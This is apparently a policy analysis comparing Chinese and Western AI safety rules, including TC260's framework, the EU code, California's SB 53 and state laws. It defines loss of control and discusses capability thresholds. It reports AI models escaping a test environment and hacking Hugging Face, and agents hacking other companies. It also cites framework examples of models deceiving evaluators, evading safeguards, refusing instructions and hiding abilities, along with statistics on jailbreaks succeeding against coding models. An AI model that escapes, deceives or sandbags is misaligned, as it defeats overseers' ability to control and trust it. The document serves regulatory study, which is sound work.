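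The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, is more sceptical about urgency. In November 2025 it proposed ranking AI risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. It rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority, judging it very severe but unlikely in the near term, and rated data leaks by chatbots in certain industries a medium priority. CAICT still recommended monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. Its ranking is now a year old, and the misbehaviour that TC260 described in version 3.0 makes it harder to defend the judgement that loss of control is unlikely.

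CAICT took cyberattacks more seriously and had evidence of the risk. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and rated nine of them medium risk and two high risk. When non-experts asked for attack code in ordinary language, they got working code in 32.7% of attempts. In 9.5% of the outputs, the code could do harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced tricks to get past their safeguards. According to AI Safety in China, the same report contained nothing on chemical, biological or nuclear risks, which was surprising because CAICT's president had stressed them in public.

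CAICT also compared Chinese safety tests with foreign ones. The methods overlap, but the Chinese tests mainly check whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions.

The central government has been more selective about which weapons it mentions. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, it warned that the risks from combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses were becoming more prominent. It did not mention dangers from AI in the sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues. The newsletter AI Safety in China suggested that the government may have singled out chemicals to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently co-hosted. The newsletter reported that by September 2026 the country's AI regulator was also flagging loss of control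 and the use of AI in biology.

China also has a counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and other countries: the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the launch as part of a shift towards more concrete talk about catastrophic risk.

### What companies have promised and done

In a December 2024 safety pledge, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies promised to set up safety teams, test models by attacking them, and do research on frontier safety. The pledge does not set a level of danger at which a company must stop. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had accepted a stricter commitment at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Along with Western developers, it promised to define what level of risk would be intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below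 that level.

Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, cited two heads of Chinese companies, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai, who have both publicly discussed artificial general intelligence and stressed safety evaluation. According to AI Safety in China, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages and ByteDance set up a new safety department.

Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, gave up some capability for safety. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training. Its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. But the previous model had scored only 33%, so the new one was still much better at hacking. Moonshot let anyone download it less than two weeks later.

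These examples do not amount to a general change. Asia Society found that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as compliance rather than as a research priority of their own. If that is right, they will mostly do what regulators require, which for now is to test content. They might then also adapt quite quickly to a licence that required tests for weapons risks.

### The AI law

A comprehensive AI law could give the government clear power to stop a dangerous model. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer, and by late 2025 the law did not seem urgent. When China revised its Cybersecurity Law that autumn, it added provisions on AI but no new binding obligations for AI developers, as AI Safety in China pointed out.

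Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led the drafting of one model law, wants a "safety valve" that would let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI. Zhou cited warnings that misaligned superintelligent systems could threaten human survival, and proposed strict conditions to prevent abuse of the power. But Zhou admitted that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive law now, according to AI Safety in China.

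The law may come sooner. Experts were circulating drafts in October 2026. ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026) that China's economic planning agency said on November 3 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The announcement does not settle whether the law will cover catastrophic risk or mainly strengthen the rules on content.

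### A domestic roadmap or diplomacy?

Foreign governments have to decide how seriously to take the framework. It may be a plan for domestic rules, in which case Chinese developers may one day face requirements similar to a standard that covers only catastrophic risks. But if it is mainly diplomacy, its warnings may be meant only to make China look like a responsible power.

Sheehan and Singer found some evidence that the framework was meant to serve diplomacy. Version 2.0 says that TC260 created the first version to promote consensus among governments and to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals made to other countries in 2023. Both versions came with official English translations, and version 2.0 calls for countries to share information about emerging threats. European standards experts accepted the international purpose without questioning it, and SESEC's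 *China Releases AI Safety Governance Framework* described version 1.0 as a neutral tool well suited to adoption abroad.

Sheehan and Singer had stronger evidence for a domestic purpose. Version 1.0 had already led to Chinese standards. TC260 released version 2.0 at Cybersecurity Week, a thoroughly domestic event, although the United Nations General Assembly met the following week. At the UN meetings, China presented a different initiative, about spreading AI through the economy. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the framework was mainly a roadmap for the Chinese bureaucracy, though China also offered it as an example to other countries.

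Version 3.0 fits that conclusion but puts somewhat more emphasis on diplomacy. As before, TC260 released it at Cybersecurity Week with an English text. It also calls for a global governance framework and gives a leading role to the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025.

However, a domestic roadmap does not guarantee that China will act on all of it. TC260 moved from guidance to a mandatory standard on labelling within about a year, but it has no comparable standard on weapons or loss of control two years after first writing about them. Many Chinese experts and people in industry are still more concerned with filing, content compliance and American chip restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers largely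 see AI as powerful but governable, which would explain why they feel less urgency.

The slow progress on catastrophic risk could also mean that the leadership is undecided. In May 2026, a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but that officials had not made up their minds about it. The warnings have become stronger since then, in version 3.0 and in a November essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*. Even one mandatory test for weapons knowledge would be better evidence of a decision than these warnings.

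## What do Western frameworks require, and do they agree with each other?

Western frameworks agree on three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks and loss of control. Under all of them, each developer writes its own safety plan and a government checks, with varying strictness, that the developer follows it. They disagree about whether manipulation and threats to fundamental rights belong on the same list, and about whether a government should be able to block a model's release.

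### The four risks in the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains one way to do so. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every maker of general-purpose models, while its third and last chapter, on safety and security, applies only to makers of models with systemic risk.

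The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The experts who led the work on the safety chapter assumed that it would cover only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to limit the rules to the most capable models.

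Every company that signs the chapter must assess four named risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. A model might make it much easier to carry out an attack, or make the attack much worse.
- Loss of control. The code lists misalignment, deception and self-replication among the possible causes.
- Cyber offence. A model might enable large, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
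- Harmful manipulation. A model might help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

A signatory must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples include discrimination, false content, and harm to privacy, the environment, democratic processes and non-human welfare. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the European market, and can spread at scale.

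### From identifying a risk to accepting it

Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at biology. Before releasing it in Europe, the company first identifies the systemic risks and describes how each might arise. For example, an amateur might ask the model for help growing a dangerous virus.

The company then analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how its answers could lead to harm, and estimating how likely and how severe that harm would be. Its testers must try at least as hard as a realistic attacker, and must guard against the model hiding its abilities during tests. The chapter gives 20 working days as a suitable period for most evaluations. Independent evaluators must test the model too, unless the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, or the company looks for qualified evaluators and cannot find any. The final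 estimate can be a probability or just a label such as "moderate".

Next, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the results with "tiers" it has defined itself. The tiers must describe what a model can do in measurable terms, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company also has to leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or users find a way around the safeguards.

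If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model if necessary, and repeat the whole assessment before going ahead. Once it judges the risk acceptable, it sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must justify the decision and include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test.

As a basis for a licence, the code's weakness is that companies set their own tiers. It does not specify how much help with a virus is too much, so two companies could draw the line in different places and both comply, provided each could justify its choice. In talks on a common standard, the EU could therefore offer a procedure for setting a threshold, but no actual threshold.

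The chapter also exempts a company from protecting a model against theft if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little. But Chinese companies make the best open models, so a release by Moonshot or DeepSeek could relieve a European company of its security duties.

### Who has signed, and what the AI Office has done

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still comply with the Act and prove its compliance in some other way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. No large Chinese developer is among them, and neither is Meta, which complained that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial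 signatories released* (2025) reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. It objected that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and that the copyright rules went too far. This is mildly encouraging for a standard limited to catastrophic risks, since a company that disliked European regulation accepted the safety rules when it could sign them separately. The precedent is imperfect because the chapter also covers manipulation and fundamental rights.

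For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). When enforcement began, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts behind the safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit.

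The first test of the EU's AI Act came in July, before the EU's enforcement powers took effect, when two OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

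On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that makers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. By October, the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other companies. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disputed the Act's scope. The Act applies to models that companies place on the European market, so it is less clear whether it covers a model that escapes during internal testing.

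In November, the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to go beyond questions and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves.

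### California's definition of catastrophe

California has a much narrower law. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

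- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Two separate attacks that each injured 30 people would not meet the definition, nor would a model that swung an election if nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. Read literally, the second item also leaves out cyberattacks that a human hacker directs with a model's help, which are central to the EU's cyber offence risk. SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in much the same form.

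The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, have the heaviest duties. Brookings, the Washington think tank, estimated that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It can also apply to developers based outside California. Alibaba's revenue is far above the threshold, so whether it could be covered would depend mainly on how much computing power it uses and whether California could enforce the law against it.

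A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk, when a model's abilities become dangerous enough to require action, and how it protects the model from theft. It must publish a summary of its risk assessment before or when it releases a new frontier model. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk have legal protection.

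Under SB 53, California does not approve models or decide whether a developer's thresholds are strict enough. A developer could write a lenient framework, follow it and stay within the law. One that broke its own promises could be fined up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a large developer. SB 53 therefore falls short of a licensing system, although it does make false statements about catastrophic risk illegal.

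### How New York and Illinois differ

New York nearly went further with its RAISE Act. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass harm. The governor signed the Act that December after negotiating changes, and signed the amended text on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text does not include the ban on release. It also omits third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, and sets lower fines than first proposed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

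The amended RAISE Act is close to SB 53. The two laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But New York's law exempts academic institutions and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

When New York's Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, a fifth of the time California allows. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A report must state whether the incident involved a model in internal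 use, according to IRMI, an insurance research publisher. That would be useful for incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Large developers will help pay for oversight.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, a requirement that New York dropped. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes this as the notable difference from the other two laws. The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions rules on the auditors' access and on publishing the results. The governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

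The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concluded that the three states had together set a de facto national standard, since developers will operate the same models in all of them. The Illinois audits could matter most for a common licensing standard, because a foreign government that would not accept an American company's own claims might accept a report from an auditor it trusted.

### How a developer's own policy works

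The state laws and the EU code all build on a practice that developers began before any law required it. A company describes a dangerous ability, tests each new model for it, and promises particular safeguards if a model has it. The practice and the law are now hard to separate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, based its sample policy for an imaginary company, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), mainly on the EU code's safety chapter, but also on features common to existing company policies.

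Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, has, for example, one capability threshold for existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a separate, higher one for new kinds. Roughly, a model crosses the first threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

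Crossing the lower threshold triggers two sets of safeguards, one against misuse and one against theft of the model. Classifiers watch conversations as they happen and block detailed help with such weapons, though Anthropic can exempt vetted users who need the information for legitimate research. Outsiders earn rewards for finding ways past the classifiers. The safeguards against theft include requiring two people to authorise access to the model and limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems.

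Anthropic first applied these safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule that out. The security measures were meant to stop criminals and most other attackers, though not the most sophisticated state-backed ones. A common licensing standard between rival states would almost certainly have to address that gap, because each government would worry about the other's spies.

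Companies can also rewrite their policies. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not make a model safe enough, whatever its competitors did, but the 2026 version dropped that unilateral promise. In April 2025, OpenAI similarly reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Critics see these changes as proof that voluntary limits do not last. The changes also support the case for a common standard, since both companies were worried about being the only one to stop.

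### Where Western governments disagree

EU and California law would treat a model that could persuade millions of people to believe a lie differently. A European developer has to assess that ability as a systemic risk, and may have to withhold the model. Under California's SB 53, the ability would matter only if the model also met the law's test for deaths, injuries or property damage. Developers disagree too. OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers tracked under its safety framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later.

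There are reasonable arguments for both approaches. Manipulation at scale could undermine elections, and the damage might be as hard to reverse as that of a cyberattack. But manipulation is much harder to measure than help with a weapon, and measuring it requires regulators to decide which kinds of persuasion are illegitimate. A standard limited to catastrophic risks would avoid that question by leaving manipulation out, but it would mean asking the EU to accept less than its own code requires.

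The US federal government has no AI licensing law. The Biden administration promoted AI safety and set up an institute for it, but the Trump administration moved away from the term in 2025. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that February that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre still evaluates models, including Chinese ones, for national security risks.

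The government has become more worried since then, but it still prefers agreements to laws. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House pressed Meta to join a voluntary review of new models in which OpenAI, Google and others already took part. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. They promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking, bring in independent evaluators, and have a board committee review progress.

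Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described it as a stopgap while the president opposed federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked. Democrats have since won both chambers, and Uuk reported that the EU hopes the change will make a global agreement easier.

Companies' choices between the American and European approaches follow no simple pattern. Meta refused the EU code but signed the White House agreement, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the EU code, attended the White House meeting but left without signing the agreement.

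A Chinese negotiator could fairly ask which of these Western positions a common standard would represent. The EU can take a model off the market, the three states rely mainly on publication and reporting, and the White House has a voluntary agreement and an informal clearance process that has already delayed some releases. All of them cover hacking, but they don't share a threshold or a penalty.

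### The order on "woke AI"

The US federal government has set conditions on what models say about politics, at least for models it buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should give accurate answers and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

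The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology that distorts answers. It describes, among other failures, an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders. A vendor that breaks the terms can lose its contract and have to pay for the model's removal.

The order is much narrower in reach than China's content rules. A Chinese company must meet content requirements before it can offer a chatbot to the public, even if it never sells to the state. An American company can ignore the order if it gives up federal sales, and still offer the same chatbot to everyone else. The order acknowledges that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. To enforce the order, the White House budget office's December 2025 guidance mainly has agencies ask vendors for documents, such as usage policies and descriptions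 of the model. It has nothing like the Chinese standard's banks of political questions, keyword library or 90% pass rate.

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, defended the order to the Associated Press as fairly light-touch and rejected comparisons with Chinese censorship. He argued that it does not tell companies what their models must or must not say, and that a developer could keep an ideological slant as long as it disclosed the slant. It is also reasonable to let a government choose what it buys, because an agency that uses a model to answer the public has good reason to want accurate and impartial answers.

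Critics reply that the government's own definition of neutrality is not neutral. The order lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of the problem, although researchers study both. Senator Edward Markey urged technology companies to resist the order, warning that it would reward them for chatbots that do not upset the administration. Jim Secreto, a Commerce Department official under President Biden, called the approach softer than China's but still coercive, because companies would censor themselves to keep federal contracts.

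How far that pressure reaches depends partly on whether companies make a separate version of their products for the government. If they do, the order will have little effect on anyone else. But training a frontier model is expensive, so a company may prefer to adjust one model for all its customers. The order would then change what ordinary Americans hear from a chatbot, even though no law applying to them required it.

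## Which catastrophic risks do both sides name, and do they mean the same things?

Chinese and Western texts both name weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control as dangers of advanced AI, but they sometimes use the same words for different things. Version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework warns that AI might one day vie with humanity for control, according to Jiang (2025) in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*. The framework also refers to "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, as the Carnegie Endowment noted. If a terrorist got weapons knowledge from a chatbot, a Western text would call it misuse, not loss of control.

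### The texts side by side

The table compares the main Chinese texts with the EU code and California's SB 53. The last column lists the EU's duties as binding because the AI Act is binding, although the code under it is voluntary.

| Risk | Chinese texts | Western texts | Does the text bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Framework 2.0: extremists or terrorists could use AI to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | EU code: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. SB 53: expert-level help with such weapons | China: no. EU and California: yes, but each developer sets its own limit |
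| Cyberattack | Framework 3.0: unskilled attackers, autonomous cyberweapons, and agents that attack on their own initiative | EU code: large, sophisticated attacks. SB 53: attacks with no meaningful human oversight | China: no. EU and California: yes, but each developer sets its own limit |
| Loss of control | Framework 3.0: models that refuse instructions, get around safeguards or deceive evaluators | EU code: humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. SB 53: a model evades the control of its developer or user | China: no. EU and California: yes, but each developer sets its own limit |
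| Manipulation of opinion | Interim Measures: services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Generative AI standard: subversion, separatism, false and harmful information | EU code: strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour. SB 53: not covered | China: yes, before launch. EU: yes. California: no |
| Open model weights (the files that let anyone run a model) | Framework 3.0: users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy | Not a named risk in the EU code or SB 53, though both cover the theft of unreleased models | China: no. EU and California: only the duties on theft |
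| Supply chains | Framework 3.0: faulty components, and export controls that cut off chips and software. Generative AI standard: checks for backdoors and vulnerable components | Not a named risk in the EU code or SB 53. The United States restricts chip exports under separate rules | China: the component checks, in practice, through the filing system. United States: the export rules, as trade law |

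Both sides name weapons as a risk, but their texts differ on which users are dangerous. Version 2.0 focuses on extremists and terrorists. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses a wider definition that also covers significant help to states. The difference would matter a great deal in a treaty between nuclear powers, because a licensed developer that helped its own government design a warhead would breach a rule based on the wider definition but not one limited to terrorists.

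The list of weapons varies too. TC260 included missiles, while Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* limits its weapons category to chemical and biological risks. Chemical and biological weapons are on every list, so they would be the easiest place to start a common standard.

### Under whose control?

The phrase "loss of control" leaves open who is supposed to have control. SB 53 names the developer and the user. The EU code's definition, which METR restates in its sample policy, refers only to "humans". Google DeepMind worries about models that override their operators, according to Digital Watch's *Google DeepMind updates AI safety framework for advanced risks*. In version 3.0, TC260 wants AI to remain under the control of *renlei* (人类), which can mean either "humans" or "humanity". But its examples are mostly about users, such as a model that keeps working after a user tells it to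 stop.

These definitions classify a case the same way when everyone wants the model to stop, but they can differ when people disagree about that. For example, a criminal might download an open model, remove its safeguards and use it to run scams. Under the EU's definition nobody has lost control, because a human can still direct the model and shut it down, even though the developer can neither repair that copy nor switch it off. SB 53 might not cover the case either, because the model is doing what its user wants and it would be hard to argue that it evaded anyone.

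China's government also expects to have a large role. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025). In a 2026 speech, President Xi called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and to build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American research institute MIRI, presents the speech as evidence that China wants to coordinate on AI.

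Under SB 53 and the EU code, the developer is mainly responsible for noticing, containing and reporting an incident. Chinese officials may want any common standard to let governments order a shutdown directly. American developers would probably accept such orders more readily from Washington than from Beijing.

Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, told readers of the CAC's website that version 2.0 of the Chinese framework was also meant to safeguard national security and social stability, as well as humanity's long-term survival, Jiang reported. A model that obeyed a dissident perfectly would be under human control, but a Chinese official might still see it as a threat to social stability. A common standard would have to distinguish loss of human control from threats to social stability, or its rules on "loss of control" could bring political content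 back into the standard.

Nor do the texts agree on how serious an event must be. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed 130 works and found no shared definition. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, drew 12 scenarios from these works and compared how much harm each would do and how hard it would be to stop. It then proposed three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, but too little to count as a national-level event.
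- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult, though not impossible, to contain.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and ends in human extinction.

A Chinese case from early 2026 shows why the degrees are useful. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. China's national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand its users and delete emails or important production data. The central government restricted OpenClaw's use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. Zhang and colleagues call the risk a limited but real instance of an AI departing from what its user intended. In Apollo's terms, a few deleted inboxes would be a deviation. A standard for catastrophes should not cover them, but it would need to cover an agent that deleted data across a country's hospitals and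 could not easily be stopped.

Some definitions would also cover things developers do on purpose. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* counts systems that recursively improve themselves as a form of loss of control, even if they obey every order. The EU code treats self-improvement only as a possible cause of loss of control. AI companies already use their models to help build better ones, so they would strongly resist the broader definition.

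### Where manipulation ends and political speech begins

Under the EU code, a campaign can distort people's beliefs through persuasion and personalised targeting, even if it contains no lies. Election campaigns also use these methods to change the beliefs of large populations, so the scope of this risk depends almost entirely on what counts as "distortion".

Chinese rules require a service to file because of its potential influence, whether or not it deceives anyone. The generative AI standard also directs companies to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", in CSET's translation. A European regulator would be unlikely to ask for agreement with mainstream opinion, because people can hold unpopular beliefs without having been manipulated.

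Two examples show how the approaches differ. If a chatbot wrote accurate and moving leaflets calling people to a street protest, Chinese assessors could fail the leaflets for undermining social stability. The EU code would probably not apply, because the leaflets would not distort anyone's beliefs. If a government used a model to send millions of its citizens personalised, misleading messages praising its policies, that would fit the EU's definition well. Chinese assessors could object to false information in the messages, but the Chinese list of risks was not written to address praise for official policy.

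Both sides would probably object to a covert foreign campaign that used fabricated videos to start a panic. They could share a rule against such campaigns if it defined them by the fabrication and the panic rather than the opinions involved. But each government would still suspect the other of running them.

Some of China's concerns about manipulation are less political. In version 3.0, TC260 warns that robots designed to seem human could make people emotionally dependent and manipulate them. A Western regulator could easily agree, although this is mainly a consumer protection issue.

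Official Chinese texts rarely treat persuasion as a dangerous ability of the model itself. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, found that few in China recognise this risk, while concern is much wider among American developers. They added that China has always regulated algorithms that can mobilise people, so mass persuasion by AI could still become a concern there.

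American developers have since diverged on manipulation. Meta leaves it out; its three categories of catastrophe are cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own safety framework in 2025, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its regulatory obligations, includes harmful manipulation. OpenAI seems to track the risk where a regulator expects it to.

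### A public service or the model itself

China's generative AI standard applies to services that use the technology to provide content "to the public". According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on certifying AI systems, the Chinese government classifies risk mainly by a system's capacity to shape political discourse. On that view, it makes sense to leave out models the public can't use, since they can't shape public opinion.

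The same reasoning fails for catastrophic risk, because an unreleased model can escape, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, or be stolen.

The European Commission's guidelines, by contrast, define a model's life as beginning at the start of its main training run, and the company must assess and reduce systemic risk throughout. METR's sample policy gives an example of how this could work. Its imaginary developer runs quick tests each time the effective computing power used in training doubles, and repeats them before giving new teams access, adding new tools or letting the model run important internal operations. Digital Watch reported that Google DeepMind also reviews safety before large internal deployments.

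A developer that trained a very capable model and let only its own engineers use it for six months would need no filing in China during that time, whatever the model could do. Version 3.0 has safety guidelines for developing models, but they are not binding. In California, the developer would already have duties if it was large enough, including reporting critical incidents. In the EU, it would have to assess the model from the start of training if it meant to sell it there. If it never meant to, lawyers would disagree about whether the AI Act applied.

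Open models complicate the Chinese approach further. A company that publishes a model's weights but runs no chatbot could argue that it provides no service to the public. Someone else who builds a chatbot on those weights would need the filing, but by then people worldwide might have copies.

A common standard would be simpler if it regulated the model. Rival governments could agree that a developer should test a powerful model before its own staff rely on it, without agreeing on what a public service is. China would have to change more than the West, because its regulators would not learn from the filing system that such a model exists.

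### Pass rates and capability thresholds

A Chinese assessor measures how often a model's answers contain something prohibited, while an assessor who applies a capability threshold measures the most dangerous thing the model can do. A good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the other.

For offensive text, an average is a sensible measure. If a tenth of a chatbot's answers to provocative questions are rude or defamatory, the harm is roughly proportional to the number of bad answers, and the company can delete them and apologise. For weapon instructions, the harm comes from the first complete answer, and the person who wants it can keep asking. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

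1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model has a one-in-ten chance of failing on each attempt, a user has a 52% chance of at least one success after seven attempts and a 90% chance after 22. With a failure rate of one in a thousand, the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts is still about 63%. These figures treat attempts as independent, but a skilled attacker learns from each refusal, so the true chances may be higher.

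A Chinese model with a 90% pass rate might fail only by making crude jokes, so the rate does not mean that it gives out weapon instructions one time in ten.

Under METR's sample policy, a model crosses the threshold for dangerous hacking ability if it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Testers must draw out the model's best performance, and outside evaluators get a version with minimal safeguards. Under the Chinese standard, assessors test the model with its refusals in place, so training it to refuse more often can raise its score even though its underlying hacking ability may not change.

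A developer whose model crosses a capability threshold may go on if it adds safeguards, so crossing one isn't a failure in the way that scoring 89% is. In METR's example, the developer must protect the model from most thieves and check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities. Google DeepMind has added earlier warning levels, which trigger a proportionate assessment before a model reaches a critical threshold, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

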